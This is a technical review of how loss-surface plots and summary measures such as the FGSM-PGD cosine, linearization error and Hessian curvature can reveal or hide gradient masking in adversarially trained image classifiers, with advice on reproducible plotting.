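The plots by You and Lee paired the gradient with one random direction, as many published plots do. For a CIFAR-10 image, such a plane covers two of 3,072 dimensions, and the random axis usually reveals much less about the loss surface than the gradient axis does.

### What a random axis leaves out

The slope along an axis depends on the cosine between that axis and the gradient. Li and colleagues give the average size of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions as roughly

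√(2/(πd))

The formula still holds when only one of the directions is random, so it applies to a random axis and the gradient of any classifier. The average absolute cosine between them is 0.014 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 pixel values.

Suppose the loss is linear within the perturbation budget and FGSM raises it by 5. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, a random sign vector of the same size raises or lowers the loss by 5/√d on average, where d is the number of input dimensions. That is 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, only about one random sign vector in 100,000 would change the loss by at least a tenth as much as FGSM, so plotting a hundred random planes instead of one is still unlikely to reveal such a change.

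Random axes hide curvature even more, because it depends on the square of a cosine. The Hessian H has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature along one of them. If a random unit vector v has a component cᵢ along the i-th eigenvector, the curvature along v is

vᵀHv = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_d c_d²

The squared components of a random unit direction along the Hessian's d eigenvectors add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The expected curvature of the loss along that direction is therefore the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, divided by d. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 3,071 are zero, the curvature along a random direction averages 0.03 and exceeds 1 only about once in 30 million draws.

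The difference matters to an attacker. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of length 0.3 spread evenly across the pixels changes each one by about 1.4/255. The curvature alone adds ½ · 100 · 0.3² = 4.5 to the loss along the curved eigenvector, but only 0.0015 on average along a random direction.

Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel along a random direction. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, constructed a function with equally many directions of curvature 1 and −1, so its average curvature is zero. If there were 500 of each, the curvature along a random direction would typically be only about 0.04 in magnitude.

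Input loss surfaces seem to be the kind that random slices represent worst. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018) computed all 3,072 Hessian eigenvalues for 100 test images and found that only a few were large. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) uses this pattern to explain why networks tolerate random noise. They behave almost like linear classifiers along most random directions, but the few highly curved directions leave them open to attack.

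The gradient is a much better axis than a random direction for showing curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Squaring these values suggests that a slice along the gradient shows at least 18 percent of the largest curvature before fine-tuning and 81 percent after, compared with 0.03 percent for a random slice. But neither network was a known case of gradient masking, and a misleading gradient may align less closely with the direction of greatest curvature.

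### What carries over from weight space

Researchers worked out most of these limits for plots of loss over a model's weights, though they disagreed about how much random planes hide. Li and colleagues argued that the curvatures on a random plane are weighted averages of the full surface's curvatures. If the loss curves downwards somewhere on the plane, the full surface must too. But a bowl-shaped plot shows only that upward curvature outweighs downward curvature.

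"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" checked whether its plots had missed any negative curvature by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian at every plotted point. In the regions that looked like bowls, the negative eigenvalues were insignificant. For a DenseNet, they were less than 1 percent of the size of the positive ones over a large part of the plot.

Böttcher and Wheeler were less reassured. They built a second function that curves upwards in 1,000 directions and downwards equally strongly in 800. Its centre is a saddle, a point from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Of 10,000 random planes through that point, only about 0.5 percent showed a saddle.

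They found the same effect in trained networks. A ResNet-56 with 855,770 weights, whose extreme eigenvalues were −16.4 and 5,007.9, appeared to be at a minimum on a random plane but at a saddle on the plane of the two corresponding eigenvectors. For a DenseNet-121, the extremes were −109.1 and 1,937.5, so the largest negative curvature was only 5.6 percent of the largest positive one in size. Moving a short way along the direction of negative curvature still cut the training loss to less than a tenth of the lowest value on the random plane, although the loss on test images was large there.

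Böttcher and Wheeler also dispute the claim about weighted averages. They say a random plane averages the entries of the Hessian, not its eigenvalues. But vᵀHv is a weighted sum of eigenvalues for any direction v, including the most and least curved directions within a plane, which supports Li's team on this point. The practical warning doesn't depend on who is right, because either kind of average can hide extreme values.

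The formulas for the cosine and the average curvature apply unchanged to inputs, but the results about saddles must be adapted. Training moves the weights towards a point where the gradient is close to zero, and a random plane through that point can hide directions in which the loss still falls. The gradient at an image is usually not zero, and an attacker wants the loss to rise. The main danger in an input plot is therefore that it hides a few directions of large positive curvature among thousands where the curvature is near zero or negative.

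Böttcher and Wheeler recommend using the eigenvectors with the largest positive and negative eigenvalues as axes. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) repeats the advice, and *Landscaper* (2026), a tool for weight-space plots, typically samples along the top two to five eigenvectors. Finding them doesn't require the whole Hessian. Standard algorithms need only its product with a series of vectors z, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate for inputs from two gradients:

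Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

The distance h matters because many networks are piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere. A larger h captures the change in slope that an attack encounters between one linear piece and the next.

Even so, these eigenvectors describe the surface only near the image. On the toy surface from the first section, the small ridge along a has the strongest curvature near the image. The surface curves much less along b, the direction that leads to a misclassification.

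### A square plot and a diamond-shaped budget

When both axes are vectors of signs, as in the plots by Vivek and Babu, the points within the budget form the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ ε. This diamond covers half the area of the square that runs from −ε to ε on each axis. On a 41 by 41 grid over the square, 841 of the 1,681 points are within the budget. A high loss in a corner of the square is no evidence against the defense, because the perturbation there is twice the budget.

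Halving both axes puts the whole square inside the budget, but the plot then stops at ε/2 along the gradient and leaves out the FGSM example. Keeping the full range and drawing the diamond on it is better. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a study of adversarial training with unlabelled images, does this for its budget of 8/255.

The shape of the region within the budget depends on the plot's axes. On the toy surface it was a square because each axis changed a different pixel. With two random Gaussian directions of unit length on CIFAR-10, the region is nearly a circle with a radius of about 15ε, so a plot from −ε to ε covers less than 1 percent of its area. Plotting code can draw the boundary for any axes by computing the largest pixel change at each grid point and tracing the contour where it equals ε.

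### False reassurance

A loss surface can look harmless because the plot leaves out or flattens the dangerous part. This error is more serious than a false alarm because it can lead researchers to trust a defense that does not work, whereas a false alarm only leads them to run some extra attacks.

Some of the flatness in a loss plot comes from cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues worked through an example with ten classes in which all nine wrong logits are equal. The loss falls from 2.30 to 0.37 as the correct logit's lead over them grows from 0 to 3, but by only about 0.05 as the lead grows from 5 to 8. An attack that cuts the lead from 8 to 5 has therefore gone more than a third of the way to an error, but the plotted loss has barely risen.

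Automatic vertical scaling can also mislead. Plotting software usually fits the axis to the highest value on the grid. If the loss reaches 20 in a corner outside the budget, a ridge of 0.3 at the centre takes up only 1.5 percent of the height. A coarse grid can miss the ridge entirely. A range as small as the one in *DRIFT* can be too narrow to show the surface bending.

The choice of images also matters. If four randomly chosen images all have smooth slices, up to 53 percent of all images could still have a ridge on the same kind of slice, according to the calculation that Pan applied to four training runs. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 randomly chosen images, all with smooth slices. The calculation doesn't apply if someone picked the images because their slices looked smooth.

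The loss surface usually looks more favourable around training images than around test images, because training shaped it there directly. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* mentions that one of its methods reached nearly 100 percent robust accuracy on training images. The strongest model in the study reached 56.30 percent on test images. The two figures come from different attacks and possibly different models, but the gap is large enough that plots around training images are poor evidence about new images.

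Some plots offered as evidence against gradient masking show how the loss changes with the model's weights. They should show how it changes with the input, because an attacker changes the image and leaves the weights alone. *MIMIR* (2023), which proposes a way of pretraining robust vision transformers, uses the smoothness of a weight-space plot to argue that its models' robustness doesn't come from masking. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, weight-space plots did not distinguish the robust network from the ordinary one.

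### False alarm

Automatic scaling can also make rounding errors look like large peaks and valleys. If the loss varies by only 0.0001 over the whole slice, the software stretches that variation to the full height of the figure. Comparing two defenses fairly requires the same vertical limits in both plots.

A regular grid can produce shapes in the plot that the loss does not have. Suppose the loss has a ripple with a period of 0.9 brightness steps and the grid samples it once per step. Each reading falls slightly later in the cycle than the one before, so the plot shows a smooth wave 9 steps long. Doubling the number of grid points reveals the mistake, because a real 9-step wave would look the same on the finer grid.

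A very fine grid can reveal roughness too small to matter. An attack with steps of 2/255 jumps over a wrinkle 0.01/255 wide, although the wrinkle can still disturb the gradient if a step lands on it. The grid spacing should be somewhat finer than the attack's steps, and a close-up should have its own scale.

Bumps can also be real and harmless, as on the logit-paired MNIST network. Roughness on a random slice still deserves more attention than smoothness, because a smooth slice leaves almost all of the surface unexamined. Once finer grids and fixed random draws have ruled out an artefact, the roughness must exist in the full surface. Yu and colleagues saw highly uneven surfaces around some images on ordinary networks, even along random directions.

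### Directions from successful attacks

Tramèr et al. and Zhang et al. chose adversarial axes, which put a known error on the plot and show the loss between the image and that error. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. used the normal to the decision boundary (the direction at right angles to it), so their planes showed how the surface bends on the way to an error.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* came close to an ideal test by plotting the loss around four images on which PGD had failed and a second attack had succeeded. These were good images to choose because masking is most likely on them. The paper's strongest model had an accuracy of 61.10 percent under PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and the second attack, which aimed at each wrong class in turn, lowered this to 56.30 percent.

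The study plotted the loss along the worst perturbation that PGD had found and a random direction. Neither axis was a perturbation that had fooled the model, so the planes probably contained none of the known adversarial examples. The surfaces were rather smooth, which the study calls "(weak)" evidence against masking. In a separate check of images from the same group, PGD's final loss varied between restarts on two images, which the study cites as evidence of masking on some images. Plotting towards the successful perturbations might have shown what had stopped PGD from finding them.

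When every attack has failed, there is no known adversarial direction to plot. A plane through the failed attempts looks harmless whether the classifier is robust on that image or the defense has misled every attack in the same way.

Two other kinds of perturbation can supply an axis for the plot. One is a perturbation made on another model, which may raise the loss even if it doesn't cause an error. The other comes from an attack with a larger budget, since an attack will usually succeed if its budget is large enough. If an attack succeeds at 16/255, the plot can show whether the loss along that line rises steadily through the first 8/255 or stays flat and then jumps. Neither kind can rule out masking, because each adds only one more direction out of thousands.

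### A plot that others can check

Most published plots leave out something needed to reproduce them. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines a popular form of adversarial training and finds jagged loss surfaces at the stages of training where robust accuracy was overestimated. It names both directions, the gradient's sign and a Rademacher vector, and reports numerical measures along with the plots. But its formula, loss(x·r₁ + y·r₂), omits the image, since x and y are coordinates. Following it literally would plot the loss around an input of zeros.

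The following details are enough to repeat a plot and judge it:

1. Give the full formula, including the image, and state how each direction was made. For a random direction, give the seed. For an adversarial one, name the attack, its settings and the model that supplied the gradients.
2. State the length of each direction and its largest entry, and whether the second was made orthogonal to the first.
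3. Give the range in brightness steps, the grid spacing and any clipping of pixel values. Draw the boundary of the budget, and add a close-up of the centre.
4. Name the loss on the vertical axis and plot the logit margin as well. Mark the points where the predicted class is wrong, and use the same vertical limits for all the models under comparison.
5. For a randomized defense, say whether the draw was fixed, changed at every point or averaged, and over how many draws.
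6. State how many images were plotted, whether they come from the test set, and the rule that selected them. Fix the rule before looking at any plots. A reasonable choice is a random sample of correctly classified test images, plus a separate sample on which the main attack failed but another succeeded.
7. Publish the loss values and the code, and include the slices that did not fit the argument.

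## Measurements over many inputs that check what a plot suggests

Even a well-documented set of slices covers only a few images. A program can measure the features that people look for in a slice, such as a loss that soon stops rising along the gradient direction, and average them over thousands of images. Most of these measurements need only a few gradients per image, so they take much less computation than AutoAttack.

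### What to measure

One check is whether FGSM and PGD move an image in the same direction:

average over (x, y) of cos(δ_FGSM, δ_PGD)

Tramèr and his coauthors computed this cosine for Inception v3 in 2017. If both attacks change every pixel value by the full budget, a cosine of c means that they move a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the values in the same direction. A cosine of 0.72 therefore means 86 percent agreement, and a cosine of 0.07 means 53.5 percent, only slightly above chance.

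On the toy surface from the first section, FGSM changes the two pixels by (8, 0). PGD with the random start described there ends at (0.5, 8), so the cosine between the two changes is 0.06. But if PGD starts exactly at the image, it stops at (1, 0). The cosine is then 1, the best possible value, because both attacks failed in the same way.

A second measure compares the perturbations p⁽ⁱ⁾ from successive PGD iterations, where I is the number of iterations:

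average over (x, y) of (1/(I − 1)) · Σᵢ cos(p⁽ⁱ⁾, p⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾)

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, calls this PGD collinearity. It is high when PGD keeps moving in the direction it started and low when it keeps changing direction. The definition doesn't make clear whether p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the whole perturbation so far or a single step. If it is the whole perturbation, each one includes the one before it, so even ten unrelated steps would give an average cosine of about 0.88. Gomes reports values as low as 0.04, which make more sense as cosines between individual steps.

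The linearization error is the difference between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient predicts. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* measures it at the FGSM perturbation δ:

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

On the toy surface, the gradient predicts that FGSM will raise the loss by 4, but the loss rises by only 0.001, so the error is 4.0. In the paper's training runs, the average error jumped when catastrophic overfitting occurred. It stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, a widely used multi-step method.

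Gomes applies the same idea to z, the logit of the class that the network predicts for the original image, and divides by its value:

|ẑ(x + δ) − z(x + δ)| / |z(x + δ)|

Here ẑ is the linear prediction. Using a logit avoids the rounding that flattens cross-entropy, but the division makes the result depend on an arbitrary constant. For example, adding 100 to every logit makes this error look much smaller without changing any of the probabilities.

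Measuring the error at one perturbation can miss curvature elsewhere. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore use the largest error anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|, where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

They proved that this quantity limits how far any permitted perturbation can change the loss:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

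On the toy surface, γ is 6.56, reached at a = −8 and b = 8 or −8. The bound therefore allows for the rise of 2.56 along b, where the gradient predicts no change.

The bound requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network. Qin et al. estimated it with 50 steps of a gradient-based search, so their values may be too low. The search can also fail for the same reasons as an attack. Around a saturated image, it may never leave its starting point, which gives a γ of zero, the same score as a perfectly linear surface.

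The average gradient norm, ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂, is the simplest measure but the hardest to interpret. A sharp ridge at the image makes it large, while saturation makes it tiny. It also depends on the units, since the same network's gradient norm is 255 times larger when pixel values run from 0 to 1 than when they run from 0 to 255.

Finally, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues related the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, ν, to the Euclidean length of r, the smallest change that causes an error. If the loss is quadratic near the image, then

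‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

where g is the gradient and c is the rise in loss needed for an error. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. It approaches 1 as the curvature disappears. The result explains why upward curvature is dangerous, but the ridge that defeats FGSM bends downwards along the attack's path.

### Gomes's comparison of 25 networks

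Gomes tested several of these measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. Three were undefended, eleven had simple defenses such as FGSM or PGD training, and eleven had defenses from published papers. Gomes developed the measures on the first two groups, so the published defenses are a fairer test of them.

To decide which networks masked their gradients, Gomes first looked for suspicious attack results, mainly a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks. Six of the 22 defended networks had such results.

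These results led Gomes to plot the loss along the gradient direction, averaged over several images. The average loss rose quickly and stayed high on undefended networks, and rose much less on robust ones. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell, as in the single slices of earlier sections. Averaging can blur ridges that lie at different distances from the image, but Gomes also plotted the standard deviation and some of the individual curves.

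The table gives attack results and scores for selected networks at a budget of 8/255. CURE is a curvature penalty by Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors, adversarial interpolation is a training method by Zhang and Xu, and the Jacobian penalty discourages large gradients of the logits.

| Network | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | FGSM-PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linearization error | Gradient norm |
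|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.068 |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.020 |
| FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.397 |
| Jacobian penalty (strongest setting) | 18.5% | 10.0% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| CURE | 40.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.012 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.021 |
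| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.022 |

Gomes recommends the FGSM-PGD cosine and PGD collinearity. Among the defended networks, the cosine separates the six suspicious ones, which scored between 0.07 and 0.48, from the other sixteen, which scored between 0.58 and 0.79. Across all 25 networks, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.85 between the cosine and the gap from FGSM to AutoAttack accuracy.

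That correlation is partly built in, because the cosine and the accuracy gap both compare FGSM with a multi-step attack, so both respond when the single step goes wrong. Only two of the eleven published defenses looked masked, so the independent test is small. The accuracies are also multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that they come from about 200 images. If so, an accuracy of 39 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

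The undefended ResNet-18 has almost the same cosine as the network that underwent catastrophic overfitting, 0.06 compared with 0.07. Its loss is highly nonlinear, but PGD fools it on every image. A low cosine therefore shows nonlinearity, but it is evidence of masking only when a network also appears robust to some attack. The cosine also changes with the length of ordinary training. It was 0.29 for a ResNet-18 after 20 epochs and 0.06 after 100, although AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both networks to zero.

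A high cosine doesn't show robustness either. The network with the Jacobian penalty had a cosine of 0.67, close to the PGD-trained network's, but kept only 10.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Following its gradients was a good way to find the many adversarial examples around its images.

The cosine also misses weaknesses that PGD misses. A network trained with geometry-aware training had a cosine of 0.68, the same as a defense published by Carmon and others. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 8 points lower than under PGD for the first network (58.5 percent versus 66.5), but only 2 points lower for the second. If cross-entropy leads both FGSM and PGD in the same poor direction, the cosine is high even though both attacks are weak.

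The gradient norm was less reliable. It was very high after catastrophic overfitting, but nearly the same for feature scattering and PGD training. The worst measure in Gomes's comparison was robustness information, the cosine between the gradients at the image and at a nearby adversarial example found by the DeepFool attack. It was 0.79 for a network that had failed completely after FGSM training at 16/255 and 0.53 for one of the strongest published defenses. Gomes suspects that this measure depends too much on how well DeepFool works on each network.

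Averages, like plots, depend on which images are used. On test images, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering had the highest linearization errors of the published defenses. On training images, they had the lowest of all 25 networks, 0.014 and 0.019, so measuring this error only on training data would have ranked the two suspicious defenses first. The FGSM-PGD cosine was less misleading on training images, where these two defenses still had the lowest values of the published defenses, 0.52 and 0.53.

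Scores also depend on the architecture, so there is no universal threshold, and Gomes advises comparing a network with a robust one of the same design. The study is a single-author preprint with drafting notes still in the text, including one asking whether to remove a paragraph on limitations. Its scores are useful evidence, but other researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it to approve a defense.

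### Training a network to score well

If nonlinearity weakens attacks without removing adversarial examples, penalizing it during training should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE to test whether low curvature actually makes networks robust or only accompanies robustness. The sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z, so one could penalize that average. To save computation, they used a single direction, the signed gradient scaled to unit length, and added this penalty to the loss:

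‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

A ResNet-18's accuracy against 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 rose from 0.0 percent to 36.3 percent after 20 epochs of fine-tuning. Adversarial training reached 43.7 percent. On a larger WideResNet, accuracy was 41.4 percent against PGD with 20 steps, 41.1 percent with 100 steps, and 44.5 percent against SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Neither the extra steps nor SPSA gave much sign of masking.

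The distance h sets the scale at which CURE measures curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors used h = 1.5 and describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255, which is puzzling because the penalty would then compare gradients only 0.03 brightness steps apart. If the code used values from 0 to 1, the distance would be 6.9 steps, which fits their stated aim of measuring changes over a larger neighbourhood.

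Later tests partly confirmed CURE's robustness. Qin and colleagues measured 37.57 percent accuracy for a published CURE network under their strongest attack, and Gomes measured 33.5 percent for one under AutoAttack. These results are lower than the original ones, but accuracy fell far less than it did for the logit-squeezing networks.

Qin and his coauthors turned their own measure into a penalty, with weights λ and μ:

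L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ·∇L(x)|

Here δ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction has the largest error. The last term is needed because a linear loss can still be steep. The two penalties cover both parts of the bound.

On ImageNet, the network trained by Qin et al. kept 47.0 percent accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 39.7 percent for adversarial training. It needed only two search steps per training image instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. Qin et al. called the result state of the art in 2019, but they measured it on 1,000 test images and before AutoAttack existed. They also left out their strongest attack, which targets every wrong class in turn, because running it over 1,000 classes would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered accuracy by about 2 points for their method and 5 to 6 points for adversarial training, so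 leaving it out may have helped adversarial training more.

Penalizing a measure during training can also make it less informative. Training lowers the program's estimate of the nonlinearity, but the estimate can fall either because the loss surface has become more linear or because the search no longer finds the places where it is still nonlinear. The degenerate minimum in single-step adversarial training arises in the same way.

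An experiment by Qin and coauthors shows the danger. They trained networks with very short searches, using either ordinary adversarial training or the γ penalty alone, and plotted the loss around one CIFAR-10 image.

| Training | Search steps | Plotted surface | Unaltered images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | Jagged | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | Jagged | 76.63% | 0.00% |
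| γ penalty | 1 | Smooth | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| γ penalty | 2 | Smooth | 90.46% | 44.50% |

The one-step γ penalty produced a smooth plot but almost no robustness. The lack of a slope penalty can't fully explain this, because the two-step network also lacked one and did far better. The one-step search was too weak to enforce the linearity that the plot seemed to show. Because this training method optimizes linearity, a smooth plot is weaker evidence here than it would be for a defense that doesn't.

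*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* also penalizes the linearization error. Its single-step method was slightly more accurate than TRADES under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts (49.6 percent to 49.0), but less accurate under AutoAttack (44.3 percent to 46.4). Other single-step methods tested also lost several points under AutoAttack, so the penalty may not be responsible for the drop. Still, the result shows that PGD alone is not enough to evaluate a model trained to be locally linear.

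The same caution applies to gradient alignment and PertAlign when a training method uses them to prevent catastrophic overfitting. A better check uses a measure that training did not optimize, or at least a stronger search with different starting points and a loss based on logits.

### Validation against strong attacks

There is still little evidence that these measures can reliably identify masking. The preprint *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes a testing tool that flags masking when the average gradient norm exceeds 0.1. Talluri reports that it detects 92 percent of cases, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on only 12 configurations already known to mask their gradients, where detecting 11 would give 92 percent. Choosing the threshold on the same cases makes the rate look better than it would be on new ones.

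Talluri also applied the tool to ten published CIFAR-10 networks. It flagged the two least robust, which kept 60.27 and 43.21 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. These accuracies don't show that the networks mask their gradients, because showing that would require a large gap between accuracy under a weaker attack and accuracy under a stronger one. Across the ten networks, the gradient norm mostly rose as robust accuracy fell, so the tool may be detecting lower robustness instead of masking.

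One of the flagged networks, the random-start FGSM network by Wong, Rice and Kolter, did not look masked in Gomes's test, where it had a cosine of 0.69. Talluri reports a gradient norm of 0.14 for this network and Gomes reports 0.011, although they use the same formula. Different pixel scaling or other code details could explain the difference, but a fixed threshold cannot work if the norm varies this much between implementations.

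*DRIFT* illustrates the same problem. It treats a median gradient norm of 1.67 on ImageNet as a sign of informative gradients, while Talluri's threshold would flag a network with an average norm that high as having masked gradients. Neither interpretation is reliable without a comparison network on the same data and pixel scale.

AutoAttack is also an imperfect test of robustness. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and others that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defenses. A measure that predicts AutoAttack accuracy well could therefore miss the same weaknesses AutoAttack does.

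Other recent papers on defenses rely on attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defense with more PGD steps and stronger attacks, then with AutoAttack, to argue that it does not mask gradients. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies curvature inside the network but measures robustness with AutoAttack. Using an attack for that measurement is sensible because curvature may explain why a network resists an attack, but only an attack can produce the adversarial example that disproves its robustness.
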